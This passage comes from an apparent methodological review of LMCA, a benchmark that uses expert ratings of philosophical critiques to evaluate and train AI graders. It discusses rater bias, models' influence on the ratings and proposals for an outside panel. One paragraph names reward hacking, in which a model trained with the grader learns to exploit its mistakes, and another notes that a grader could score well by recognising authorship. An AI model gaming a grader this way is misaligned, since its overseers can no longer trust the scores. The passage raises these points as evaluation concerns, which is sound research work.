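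The original model may have mistaken fluent, confident prose for good reasoning, in which case training could have taught it merely to distrust the way language models write. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained graders kept their advantage. On Mandarin translations, two of the five did worse than the original model. Training may simply have stopped too early, because a longer run on one of the five divisions improved the results in both languages:

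| Ranking error, one test set | Original model | 3 passes through the training data | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.111 | 0.076 | 0.053 |
| Mandarin | 0.098 | 0.084 | 0.055 |

The longer run did better despite training on 262 critiques instead of 343. Rewording rules out exact phrasing as the explanation, but the researchers acknowledge that a superficial cue could survive a paraphrase. A rater's philosophical preferences would too. The trained grader had learned from hundreds of the experts' ratings and Opus 4.8 had not, so some of the improvement may come from learning these experts' standards rather than from judging arguments better.

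The difference would matter more if developers used the grader to train other models. The researchers see this as the natural next step and expect a major problem to be reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit a grader's mistakes. If the grader overvalues a certain kind of argument because the experts did, a model trained with it will learn to produce such arguments.

### One main rater from the team that wrote the rubric

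When one person rates nearly everything, her strictness, misreadings and intuitions all become part of the standard. For example, Cooper gave the critique about freedom 0.35, which marks it as less than a significant problem for the position, while the other three raters gave it an average of 0.73, which marks it as a strong objection. If only she had rated it, a model that gave it 0.73 would have looked wrong.

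On the rating test, Cooper's first ratings were 0.123 from the final average, close to the largest distance for any rater. This was partly because she had rated many of the critiques under older rubrics, without knowing they were part of a test. When she rechecked nearly all her ratings before the discussion, the distance fell to 0.077, smaller than for anyone else's first ratings. A careful second look seems to remove much of the error in her scores, but outside the test she mainly rechecked her largest disagreements with models.

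Cooper and colleagues are unusually open about their ratings. They publish how many ratings each named person gave, keep the original score whenever a rater revises one, and report how far other raters' scores were from Cooper's. Those comparisons can reveal Cooper's individual quirks, but not a view that the whole group shares.

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper that sets out the rubric, and the authors thank the other two for discussions as well as ratings. Nobody had to pass a screening test written by the team, but relying on close colleagues can be circular in the same way.

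The rubric contains choices that other philosophers might not make. Raters should read texts fairly literally, and when a position is ambiguous, they should mainly use the plausible reading that makes the critique weakest. Pointing out that most philosophers reject a view earns no credit for strength. Someone who reads more charitably, or who treats expert opinion as evidence, would give different scores without misunderstanding any of the arguments.

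A shared viewpoint would also change what the ceiling means. Suppose that 20% of the variance in the raters' true scores came from a shared viewpoint and the other 80% from the quality of the critiques. A grader that judged quality perfectly but ignored the viewpoint would have a correlation of 0.85 × √0.8 with the ratings, for an LMCA score of 76. A model could get from 76 to 85 only by learning the viewpoint. The 20% is invented, but the agreement between these raters doesn't show that the real figure is smaller.

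The paper addresses part of this risk. It reports that differences in intuition or bottom-line views caused much less disagreement than differences in interpretation, but it acknowledges a real possibility that "with a different choice of raters, our results would differ."

### Models' influence on the ratings and the critiques

Cooper rechecked the ratings on which she differed most from the strongest automated graders. This is an efficient way to find slips, but it corrects only mistakes that the models don't share. Suppose 60 of her ratings are badly wrong, and the models rate 40 of these correctly but make the same mistake as her on the other 20. Once she fixes the 40, the models will match her on all 60, including the 20 that are still wrong, so their agreement with her will overstate their accuracy.

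The team used Cooper's first ratings to compare GPT-5 with Oesterheld, Kastner and Nguyen, so rechecking could not have affected that comparison. In the rating test, Cooper had the impression that the models' judgments helped little compared with simply looking again. If so, she could recheck a random sample of ratings without seeing any model's judgment and lose little. Since the data set keeps the original ratings, the team could also publish each model's score against both those and the rechecked ones.

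Models also influenced the choice of critiques. The team had language models write a large number and had its best automated graders score them. It added some on which the graders disagreed and some that the best graders had rated highly, whether or not they deserved it, then made the final selection by hand. This is a good way to find hard cases, but it means that LMCA scores don't measure how often a grader would be wrong about an ordinary batch of critiques, and it may disadvantage the models that helped pick the critiques. It could also exaggerate the benefit of training in the Qwen experiment, because some of the weak critiques were included because automated graders tend to overrate them. The researchers mention this and consider the effect fairly weak.

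Cooper and her co-authors warn that a model could do well on LMCA in "meaningless ways" by picking up on differences between critiques from different sources. About half of the critiques in the paper's version came from models, and these were disproportionately weak, while the long ones the team wrote itself were almost always strong. The software hid the source from raters, except in some early ratings, but raters could often tell when a language model had written a critique.

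The possible gain is large. If model-written critiques averaged 0.15 and the others 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.35 overall, a program that only recognised whether a model wrote each critique would have a correlation of 0.15 / 0.35, or 0.43, with the ratings, which is an LMCA score of 43. Publishing separate scores for model-written and human-written critiques would show how much of a model's result comes from recognising authorship.

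### The case for a small expert panel

LMCA's raters had to notice that a report of a belief isn't a moral claim, and that a critique of one voting system fails if it attacks something the text never said. A larger panel of people without this skill might well side with the first Aunt Dahlia critique, as Opus 4 did. Their errors wouldn't cancel out, because many of them would make the same plausible mistake. A small group of skilled raters who discuss their reasons may therefore set a better standard than a much larger panel without that skill.

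The work is also slow. At ten minutes each, Cooper's 1,445 ratings would have taken about 240 hours. Paying several experts to do the same would multiply the cost, and few people know decision theory, ethics and AI safety and also have the patience to apply a long rubric hundreds of times.

The rating test provides the best evidence that raters weren't simply favouring conclusions they agreed with. Raters held opposite views about whether one critique's conclusion was correct, but ended up closely agreeing on how strong the critique was. If they had been rewarding conclusions they liked, their scores should have stayed apart. However, this is only one critique, and the raters had discussed it. The team could make the evidence much stronger by having raters record their view of each conclusion before scoring the critique, then checking whether critiques get higher scores from people who agree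 with their conclusions. This check needs raters on both sides, because people who share a conclusion can also share a tendency to overrate bad arguments for it.

### An outside test

The most informative addition would be a second panel of philosophers who have never worked with the team and who disagree with it, and with each other, about major questions such as consequentialism and the risks of AI. They would need the rubric and some practice, but should not be trained to match Cooper's scores. If three of them each rated the same 100 randomly chosen critiques, at ten minutes per rating, it would take 50 hours in total.

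Suppose Cooper's ratings have a reliability of 0.72, and a single outsider's ratings have a reliability of 0.50, which gives 0.75 for the mean of three outsiders. If Cooper and the outsiders differed only in random error, her scores would correlate with the outsiders' mean at √(0.72 × 0.75), or about 0.73, and the observed correlation would usually fall between 0.63 and 0.81. A correlation of 0.5 would mean that Cooper and the outsiders were measuring partly different things. The team could then ask another group to rate the critiques without the rubric. If outsiders agreed with Cooper only when they used the rubric, its rules would be the likely source of the difference.

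Professional philosophers are willing to do such work, but their standards can change. Weinberg (2026), in *A Failure of Expectation Calibration*, summarises a three-year study in which 16 philosophy scholars assessed anonymised philosophical responses. As the scholars came to recognise AI's formal competence, they also drew sharper boundaries around what they counted as genuinely philosophical thinking. An outside panel should therefore see all the critiques rewritten in one style, so that the raters can't easily tell which ones came from a model. They should also score some critiques again later, without being told they are repeats.

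Researchers could also compare a grader trained on LMCA with the judges of a contest. *A Request from an AI* (Weinberg, 2026) mentions a competition for AI philosophy that the philosophers Elliott Thornley and Zachary Goodsell organised to gauge what AI can do in philosophy. If its judges had no part in LMCA, the grader could rank the entries before the results came out. A poor match would be hard to interpret, since an essay can win for its originality, while LMCA's raters look for successful refutations. The comparison would be better if the judges also scored critiques of the entries.

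Some of the ratings also depend on facts that the team could check. When a critique claims that an example is intuitive, raters are supposed to combine their own reaction with a guess about the average person's. The team could replace that guess with a survey. For the critique about freedom, it could ask a few hundred people whether someone born without legs is any freer to walk than someone whose legs were removed by their government, and the answers might narrow the gap between 0.35 and 0.78. Other critiques depend on mathematics, such as whether a set of requirements for a voting system is inconsistent. The team could write pairs of critiques that differ only in whether the proof works, then check whether the raters and the trained grader score the critique with the faulty proof much lower for strength.
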